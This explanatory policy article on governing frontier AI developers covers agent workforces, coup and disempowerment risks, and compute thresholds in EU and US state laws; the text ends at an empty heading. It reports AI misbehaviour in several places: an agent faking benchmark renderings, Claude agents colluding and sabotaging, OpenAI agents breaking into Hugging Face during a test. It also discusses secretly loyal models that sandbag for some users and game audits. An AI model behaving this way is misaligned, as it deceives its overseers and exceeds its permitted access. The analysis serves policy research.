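# How governments can govern powerful AI held by a few developers

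## Why AI that can replace an organisation is a problem for government

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, public agencies and agreements that governments use to try to direct and limit the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies that build them. Most of these systems are large language models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by having the model predict vast quantities of text and then rewarding it for answers that people or automatic checks approve. Engineers measure the effort as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

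Most people first used such models as chatbots, which answer a question and wait for the next one. An AI agent runs on the same kind of model but carries out a task over many steps, using tools and computers, with little human direction. It opens files, writes and runs programs, reads the error messages and tries again. A developer can run thousands of agents at once and divide a job among them. The developer then owns, in effect, a workforce, and governments have much less experience with that than with companies that own powerful machines.

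### The few companies at the frontier

As of December 2026, three American companies lead the field: Anthropic (with its model Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). Their order depends on the test. When Fable 5.2 came out in November, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) noted in *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026) that it trailed a Gemini 4 model on the AutomationBench benchmark. Meta and the AI division of SpaceX come next among American companies. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba build models some months behind the leaders and publish many of them as open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and alter the parameters.

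Few others can join the handful of developers at the frontier. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for months. Nvidia designs most of those chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. A newcomer must commit billions of dollars to data centres before it has a product to sell, and hire from the few researchers who have run training on that scale. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to take power, argues that rising costs could narrow the field further. AI that speeds up AI research could also do so, since the leader would then improve faster than its competitors.

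A developer also has a less visible advantage from internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company before or without releasing it. Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class model too dangerous to release, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, and opened a model of that class to everyone only in June 2026. It still restricts access to one of its two November models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

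Developers' staff value such tools highly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher in an OpenAI survey would rather give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, than lose frontier coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but a rival whose agents are a generation older has a disadvantage that it cannot quickly remove by buying more chips.

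### Where the idea of an AI organisation comes from

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a five-level scale for tracking progress. The first level is chatbots, followed by "reasoners", which solve problems about as well as a highly educated person, then agents, then "innovators", which help to invent things. The last level is "Organizations", AI that can do the work of an organisation. Three months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a model more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks at anything a person can do through a computer, and running in millions of copies. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

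OpenAI's last level is about coordination, which turns many workers into a firm. Amodei's picture depends on the number of AIs, which can be large because the chips that trained a model can later run many copies of it at once. Neither picture gives legislators much they can use. A more usable definition of AI that can replace an organisation is a group of AI agents that together do the work of a large company, agency or military unit with few or no employees. These agents need not be geniuses, because most organisations run on competent people who do what their superiors ask.

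### How near it is

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring whether AI can do paid work from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the index, describes its design. The projects come from freelancers on the platform Upwork, cover 23 fields from architecture to audio production, and are worth more than $144,000 in total, about $600 each. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must hand over finished work. Human judges compare this work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

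In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, helped by a second agent that checked the finished files against the brief as a demanding client would and sent them back for repair. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, up from an earlier score that 凤凰网 gives as 17.9%. The best score had risen sixteenfold in thirteen months.

Nearly six projects in ten still fail, and some of the failures are hard to detect. In the July round, 新智元 reports, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings for a 3D modelling job, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. When the index tested AI judges in place of human ones, they ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. A company whose managers were also AI agents would have the same problem, because checking the work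 took the same skills as doing it.

OpenAI has measured how much work agents do in its own research division. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, people had worked more hours than the agents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) found that in October agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so part of the rise may reflect better delegation.

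Success rates varied widely around these averages. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced, and OpenAI states that people still set priorities, judge ideas and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Agents have so far taken over the work of research staff much faster than the work of their managers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules on the weekend of the September report, as Kahn (2026) relates in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

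Other tests give mixed results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Governments may not get a clear measurement for a long time.

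These figures all concern single tasks. The best example of a large undertaking is a mathematical proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one researcher and dozens of agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, by Anthropic's count. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A mathematician already held a five-year grant to do the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He thinks the result reveals nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what this kind of formal checking can now do.

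Anthropic then repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, without a researcher steering them. The team finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as much output as the first run, but it had a head start: a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 results from the first proof.

Two details in Martin's account limit what one can infer from it. The first project's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of where the work stood and stopped cooperating, and they recovered only once they had a platform that recorded every open and finished piece of work. The agents were also doing mathematics in Lean, where a wrong step does not compile. Most office work has no such checker, and neither do procurement, diplomacy and journalism. If an agent gets each step of a five-step job right 46% of the time and nobody catches the errors,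 the whole job comes out right about 2% of the time. With a perfect checker, the agent can retry each step until it passes.

Agents also work together better under orders than as equals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. The agents worked together well when one could treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but struggled as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. So the AI organisation closest to working is a strict chain of command, in which the person at the top gives orders to agents that have no independent authority.

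### What governments lose when people are no longer needed

Until now, anyone who wanted to do something large has needed many people, who can refuse, leak, strike or resign. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp's supporters took over Berlin with armed troops. Civil servants would not carry out his instructions, the central bank withheld money, a general strike stopped the city, and the putsch collapsed within days. Forethought makes the general point that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and that this reliance spreads power through a society. Soldiers can, as a last resort, mutiny against an unlawful order, but 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* observes that automated weapons could remove this check.

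Much ordinary law also depends implicitly on organisations needing people to do their work. Whistleblower statutes protect employees who report crimes, but they are no use if no employee saw the crime. Prosecutors build fraud cases on the testimony of insiders. Military law relies on soldiers to disobey plainly criminal orders. A legislature can restrain an agency by refusing to pay for more staff, but this achieves little if the agency can rent AI to do the work instead. Anthropic also observes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

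This check is imperfect. Large crimes have found thousands of willing helpers, and companies have run frauds for years that whole departments knew about. Refusal also does not always serve the public, because employees can use it to overrule the body that oversees their chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

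AI agents can refuse orders too, but whoever controls their training decides which orders they refuse, and can change that in the next version. Developers already train models to decline many illegal or harmful requests, and Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems in government and the military follow the law and not only their leaders. An AI workforce could in principle be more scrupulous than a human one. But ten thousand copies of one model are likely to make much the same judgement about an order, whereas ten thousand employees each judge it separately, and only one of them needs to call a newspaper. Forethought uses the term "singular loyalty" for an AI workforce's obedience to one leader rather than to the law or the institution. Such loyalty could make it possible for a very small group to seize power. Even without a seizure of power, it would let a company or a ministry do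 legal but unpopular things that its own staff would once have stopped.

### Company A

An invented developer helps to put a size on the problem. Company A owns 200,000 AI chips. Each chip produces 500 tokens a second, a token being a fragment of text about three-quarters of an English word long. A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI output that matches one skilled person's working day, and for Company A it takes 20 million tokens. All three figures are assumptions and describe no real company. The sum is short:

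- 200,000 chips × 500 tokens = 100 million tokens a second
- 100 million × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 trillion tokens a day
- 8.64 trillion ÷ 20 million = 432,000 worker-equivalents

The third input is the least certain, but the Fermat project offers one check on it. The project used roughly 6 billion output tokens, or 300 working days at Company A's rate of 20 million tokens a day, while five years of one mathematician's time is more than 1,000 working days. On that job, then, 20 million tokens produced more than a day's work. If an agent gets stuck, however, no number of tokens will produce a day's work. At Anthropic's list price for Fable 5.2 of $40 per million output tokens, one worker-equivalent costs $800 a day, excluding the cost of the text the model has to read.

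Since any of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten, the result is better read as a range.

| Assumption | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the chips and ten times the tokens per worker-equivalent | 4,320 |
| Either of those changes alone | 43,200 |
| As first assumed | 432,000 |
| Ten times the chips, or a tenth of the tokens per worker-equivalent | 4.32 million |
| Both of those changes together | 43.2 million |

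The low end of the range is about the size of a mid-sized public agency, and the high end is about the size of a large country's labour force. Even the high end is far below the estimate in Forethought that a single AI project will run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. That estimate assumes AI is as efficient per operation as the human brain, whereas Company A's figure depends only on the number of chips and a guess about tokens.

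This calculation overstates Company A's capacity in several ways. It assumes that every chip is used for the company's own projects, but a real developer would need most of its chips to train new models and serve customers. It also assumes that agents never fail. If they complete only 46% of their tasks unaided, as in OpenAI's October figure, 432,000 worker-equivalents yield about 199,000 days of finished work, and somebody has to identify the tasks that failed. Finally, it leaves out physical work. Company A's agents cannot install a server, guard a gate or repair a transformer, so electricians, chip suppliers and the local power company keep some leverage over the company.

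The most important omission for a government is supervision. In August, OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. At that ratio, Company A would need about 139,000 people to work alongside its 432,000 worker-equivalents. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counted running time rather than output, and the ratio reflects how much researchers chose to use agents, not how many one person could manage. Still, a company with 139,000 employees is a familiar kind of organisation, and its employees can refuse instructions or tell outsiders what it is doing. A team of a thousand agents repeated the Fermat proof with no researcher steering it. With one person for every thousand agents, Company A would need only about 430 people.

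## The dangers that limits are meant to prevent

Company A could harm a country in several unrelated ways, and a law aimed at one of them may do nothing about the others or make them worse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about the most extreme outcomes: AI with the wrong aims, human misuse, organisational failure and reckless competition need not have the same causes, so they may need different safeguards. A government therefore has to decide what it fears before it decides what to regulate. Five dangers account for most of the debate:

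- Loss of control: Company A's agents pursue something nobody asked for, and its staff cannot stop them or do not notice.
- Misuse by outsiders: a customer, thief or foreign agency uses the company's model to attack a power grid or design a pathogen.
- Seizure of power by company leaders: the chief executive turns the AI workforce against the state.
- Seizure of power by officials: a president or general uses the same workforce to get rid of courts, elections and the legislature.
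- Gradual disempowerment: firms, agencies and voters hand over one task after another to AI because it is cheaper or better, until human decisions hardly matter. Nobody plans it.

The dangers differ most in whom a regulator can trust. Company A's managers do not want their agents to run out of control or their model to help a terrorist, so they are the government's allies against those dangers, though sometimes careless ones. The company's assurances are worth much less if its chief executive is the threat. If the president is the threat, any safeguard that the president administers becomes part of it. Gradual disempowerment has no culprit to prosecute.

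Developers could lose control of an AI that is neither hostile nor conscious. They reward a model for measurable results, and it may learn to get them in ways the developers would have forbidden. Extra resources and freedom from interruption help with almost any task, so a capable agent may seek both without valuing either for its own sake. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which is evidence that such failures can begin. For one to become a catastrophe, the harm would have to spread, and attempts to stop it and recover from it would have to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence, and the 2026 incidents provide it only for the initial failure.

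Misuse is hard to prevent inside the model because the harm often depends on context. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user plans to sell shoes or steal passwords. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use a similar example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They conclude that the main defences belong at later stages of an attack, in email filters, better-secured software and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

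### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, written by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, gives the most detailed account of the two kinds of power grab. It treats company leaders and officials together because the same three conditions would help either group seize power: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty, the obedience of an AI workforce to one leader, can come about without anyone plotting it. Suppose an army under threat of war buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders, the lawyers insist that they follow the law, and nobody settles which comes first. A rule for this is hard to write because the head of state has legitimate authority, many laws are ambiguous, and courts and ministers may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis.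 If the army deploys the robots in haste, they may obey some illegal orders.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it has been built to covertly serve one person or group. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build one into a prominent model unnoticed, because at the time this took a lot of technical work and produced only crude deception. Automating the research would remove the human researchers who might notice. If AI agents do Company A's research, its chief executive can order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model can build the same loyalty into its successors. An army that later tests the product may be examining a descendant of the compromised model that has had ample opportunity to prepare for the test. Auditors may lack access to the training data, or may have weaker AI than the company they audit.

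Exclusive access means that a few people have AI abilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design that nobody else has. One company may pull far ahead of its rivals, or a few people within a company may keep the best system to themselves. Developers already withhold their strongest models for good reasons, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but this precaution against misuse can also create one of the conditions for a coup. As models become more dangerous, ordinary employees may lose access too, while a chief executive can demand an unmonitored version by arguing that it makes him more productive.

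Each condition also helps to bring about the others. Agents that openly obey the chief executive will insert a secret loyalty when told to, whereas human engineers might refuse or leak the plan. Exclusive access to the best research AI makes that loyalty harder for outsiders to find, and exclusive access to a superb AI political adviser helps a president get obedient systems into the army. Secret loyalty also produces exclusive access, because a model that everybody uses can do its best work only for the person it is secretly loyal to, underperform for other customers and give that person's opponents bad advice.

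For the final step, plotters could command military robots directly, hack into them, or build their own in automated factories. Hacking an entire army would be more plausible if one company's AI had designed most of its systems, because many of them might share the same flaws. The plotters would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. A president might not need robots, because governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let him enforce neglected laws against his opponents.

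### What the coup argument depends on

The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots that can do a soldier's work. Present systems fall well short of that and still fail at most freelance projects. Singular and secret loyalties become most dangerous only once the army or the government relies on AI. The argument does not depend on a dictatorship or a single developer. Nor does it depend on developers being able to set an AI's aims reliably, because a leader might attempt a coup with systems that only appeared loyal and then lose power to them.

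Exclusive access to powerful AI seems to be the hardest condition for plotters to meet. As long as several developers have similar models, as they do in December 2026, each can examine the others' products and the state can buy from all of them. But plotters would also need a lead over auditors, legislators and generals, and a company gains some of that lead whenever it uses a model internally for months before release.

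Warning leaders about coups could also backfire. A president who believes the warning may put his own allies in charge of the AI companies, so that if anyone seizes power, it will be an ally. The best reply appeals to self-interest. Only one small group can win a contest for power, any given contender will probably lose, and the winner can then replace his allies with AI.

A harder objection is that preventing coups could do harm if a coup would make an AI takeover less likely. Suppose that a human dictator would destroy a tenth of the value of the future and that an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If a coup ended the race to build more powerful AI, it would be the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover without it exceeded 10%. But a coup probably would not remove the danger of an AI takeover. A usurper without human supporters must give his AI a great deal of power, and he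 cannot easily have people watch it, since most people oppose him. The race with other countries might also continue. If 30% of such coups ended with the AI in charge, the expected loss would be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37, and the break-even point would rise from 10% to 37%. These figures are invented, and the answer changes with them. Governments can avoid much of the dilemma by preferring measures that reduce both dangers, such as audits that look for hidden aims in AI systems, whatever their source.

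### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody seizes it. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, buying and striking. These systems also depend on human work and cooperation, so they cannot neglect people entirely. AI that replaces human work would weaken both kinds of influence. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Losses in one system would spread to others, because money buys political influence, which in turn protects money. Eventually people could no longer command enough resources to affect what happens, and perhaps not enough to survive.

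The economic part rests on the fact that most people can spend because they can work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product, a share that has stayed remarkably stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work, wages shrink as a share of the economy and firms have less reason to produce what people want. People might still live comfortably on dividends or state benefits while making fewer and fewer of the decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

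Oil states need little tax from their citizens, so they have less reason to give them a say in government. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. Forethought uses the same comparison to argue that citizens would find a coup harder to resist, so gradual disempowerment could make a sudden seizure of power easier.

The obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing out the proceeds, would make citizens depend for their income on a state they once funded. The state would gain economic leverage over them just as it stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process. Testing models before release would not be enough, because the process could continue even if every model did exactly what its user asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore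 places much of the work after release, in how a society adopts AI and provides for people whose jobs disappear.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would fight back. Gradual scenarios contain many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down, and Jedlička finds it historically implausible that society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. People also react to what they expect, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail, so the conflict could begin before the technology arrives. This is a strong objection to the idea that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker one to the idea that it would be permanent. Strikes do little to a firm that needs no workers, so resistance would have to come while people still had something to withhold, such as their labour. Kulveit and colleagues also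 expect states with AI surveillance to stop protests early.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, endorses a reading of the American economy in 2026 in which growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and pay are rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Automation may be further along inside the AI companies, where agents already do much of the research.

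### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use such figures to argue more broadly that AI will matter as much as electricity did and spread about as slowly. Their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the changes in habits and organisation that adoption requires. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

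Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. A firm that lets an unreliable agent make expensive decisions will lose money, so it has reason to restrict the agent's permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. An agent that takes instructions too literally will fail at small jobs long before anyone trusts it with large ones. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. They worry more about inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and concentrated power, all of which people can cause with AI that works as intended.

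The claim about slow adoption has held up so far in the wider economy. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores does not refute it, because the index measures what agents can do, not how many firms use them. The claim fits AI companies much less well, since they can use a new model the day they finish it. The essay also says the risk comes mainly from deployment rather than development, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, rejecting the prediction of slow adoption and denying that governments can safely set speculative risks aside.

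The essay offers limited reassurance about coups, because Narayanan and Kapoor expressly exclude military AI. But they do predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are right, a president's AI strategist would be less formidable than Forethought supposes.

In their follow-up, they concede that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. They still oppose relying on restrictions. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and open-weight models are months behind the leading ones. Keeping a dangerous model out of circulation therefore gives defenders a little time, which they should use to secure hospitals, schools and power grids. To make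 the restrictions last, officials would need continuing authority over which models anyone may release, and an official who wanted exclusive access to a model could also use that authority to get it.

### How experts rank the dangers

Nobody can measure these dangers directly, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to judge them. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 panel members, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of the 24 listed risks that fell within their expertise, members spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion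 in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, scoring 3.47 out of 5, behind three risks that each scored 3.49: dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. The panel gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. When all members chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

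The 18% covers any concentration of power and resources, including an unfair distribution of benefits, so a lawful monopoly that enriched a few people could count as well as a coup. The confidence interval runs from 12% to 25%. The panel members are specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people often give higher odds of disaster than practised forecasters do. The scale also puts a $100 billion loss in the same class as worldwide dictatorship. The ranking deserves more weight than the percentages, although the gaps between the top categories are tiny.

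The panel also estimated that if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics, but only from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. One member explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. Across nearly all the risks, the panel assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, though the leaders of both groups are also the people most likely to seize power.

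### Where the remedies conflict

A single state-run project is the clearest example of how reducing one danger can increase another. It would end the domestic race that tempts companies to cut corners, and it could guard its models more closely against thieves and foreign spies. But Forethought points out that no comparable developer would be left to check its systems for secret loyalties, and that the officials in charge would have exclusive access to the best AI. Open weights have roughly the opposite effect. They spread power widely, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

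Another conflict concerns how obedient AI should be. Developers want systems to accept correction and shutdown so that people keep control of them, but also to refuse an owner's illegal orders so that they don't help with a coup. A model can do both by refusing to act while still letting people retrain it, but a determined owner can then train it to stop refusing. To prevent that, people outside the owner's control must be able to see and block changes to the model.

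In the table, "less" means a remedy reduces the danger and "more" means the remedy increases it. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Remedy | Loss of control | Misuse by outsiders | Seizure by company leaders | Seizure by officials | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single state-run project | Less | Less | Less, unless the project's own head is the plotter | More | Unclear |
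| Strongest models only for a few approved users | Slightly less | Less | More | More | Little effect |
| Open weights | More | More | Less | Less | Unclear |
| Models that refuse illegal orders | Less, unless they also resist correction | Less | Less, if the owner cannot retrain them alone | Less, if officials cannot retrain them alone | Little effect |
| Outside audits for hidden aims and loyalties | Less | Little effect | Less | Less, if officials do not control the auditors | Little effect |
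| Better defences for software, hospitals and power grids | Less | Less | Slightly less | Slightly less | Little effect |
| Taxes on AI that fund an income for citizens | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | More | Less poverty, more dependence on the state |

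## Which companies and systems the rules should cover

None of these remedies takes effect until a law defines who has to follow it. If legislators set the threshold too low, they burden hundreds of firms that could not cause a catastrophe and give a small regulator too many firms to oversee. If they set it too high or measure the wrong thing, they miss Company A. They can decide what to cover in four main ways: by the compute used to train a model, by what the model can do when tested, by the company's size or spending, or by how the AI is used, regardless of who built it.

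### The thresholds in force

The European Union and three American states all look first at the compute used to train a model. The EU's AI Act singles out models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced models and could affect public safety, fundamental rights or the whole EU market. *Article 51* of the Act currently presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

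California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a compute threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report to the state on risks from internal use. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote that state's RAISE Act, contains the same two figures, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as a single template, to which Illinois has added independent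 audits.

| Law | Model | Company | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | No size test | Since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | From the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

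Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its headquarters. The New York and Illinois laws would not cover a government-run project that trained the same model, because they define the "person" who must comply as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body.

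### Working out the compute

Regulators like compute as a measure because they can know it before a model is trained. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, when a thief could already steal it, but plans its compute months ahead. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that compute is fairly easy to define and verify, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small firms.

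The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard approximation for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each training token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to adjust the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for those models it makes sense to count only the active ones.

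Suppose Company A's newest model has 5×10^11 active parameters and trained on 5×10^13 tokens:

6 × (5×10^11) × (5×10^13) = 1.5×10^26 FLOP

That is fifteen times the EU threshold and one and a half times the American one, so the model exceeds the threshold in all four laws. The Commission allows the figure developers report to be off by up to 30%. If the true figure were 30% lower, at 1.05×10^26, the model would still be slightly above the American threshold.

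An official who doubts the company's figure can check it against the hardware using the Commission's second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If each of Company A's 200,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at half its peak, together they perform 10^20 a second and finish the training in about 17 days. The EU expects a developer to estimate the total before the main training run starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if it will cross the threshold.

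### What the count leaves out

A threshold on training compute works as long as training compute determines what a model can do. Belfield stated this assumption and wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if it failed. Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that it was failing, because developers were getting less of their progress from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

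Much of the progress now comes from reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage that follows pretraining. All four laws count this compute, but a small amount of it can add a lot of ability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that all training after pretraining takes 10% to 20% of the total compute. Suppose Company A halves its training text, which cuts pretraining to 7.5×10^25 FLOP, and then adds reinforcement learning in that proportion. The total is between 8.3×10^25 and 9.4×10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold, and the model may still outperform a larger one that had less reinforcement learning.

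Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, leaves a wider gap in the rules. Suppose Company A trains a model a tenth the size of its best one on 10^13 tokens. The formula gives 3×10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model does not count, but the compute used to generate private training data does, even if the developer discarded some of that data. If the large model wrote all the training text, that adds 10^25 FLOP and takes the total just past the EU threshold. If it wrote only half, the total is 8×10^24 and the small model stays below the threshold. Neither total comes near the American threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the 2026 rewrite dropped that clause.

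Another company could also start from a model that someone else has published. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If Company A released its model as open weights, a second company could add almost 5×10^25 FLOP of training, nearly five times the EU's threshold, without becoming a provider.

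The largest omission is the compute used to run a model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed that a model does better on many tasks when it has more time to work on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding while almost certainly falling below 10^26 operations. Company A's agents produce 8.64 trillion tokens a day, which takes 8.64×10^24 operations at two operations per parameter per token. About every 17 days, the company therefore uses as much compute to run its model as it used to train it. None of this running compute counts towards any threshold, although the company needs it to get the equivalent of 432,000 workers from the model.

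Automated research makes the definition uncertain. The Commission exempts experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". At Company A, agents run many of the experiments and draw the lessons. A literal reading of the exemption would not cover that work, but nobody has settled how much of it a developer would have to count.

Thresholds can also become outdated by covering too many models. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2×10^25 FLOP, already twice the EU's threshold. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring reported that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The $500 million revenue test will exempt many of their developers from the heaviest duties. The EU can update its threshold more easily than California can, because the Commission can amend it directly.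 California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Testing what a model can do

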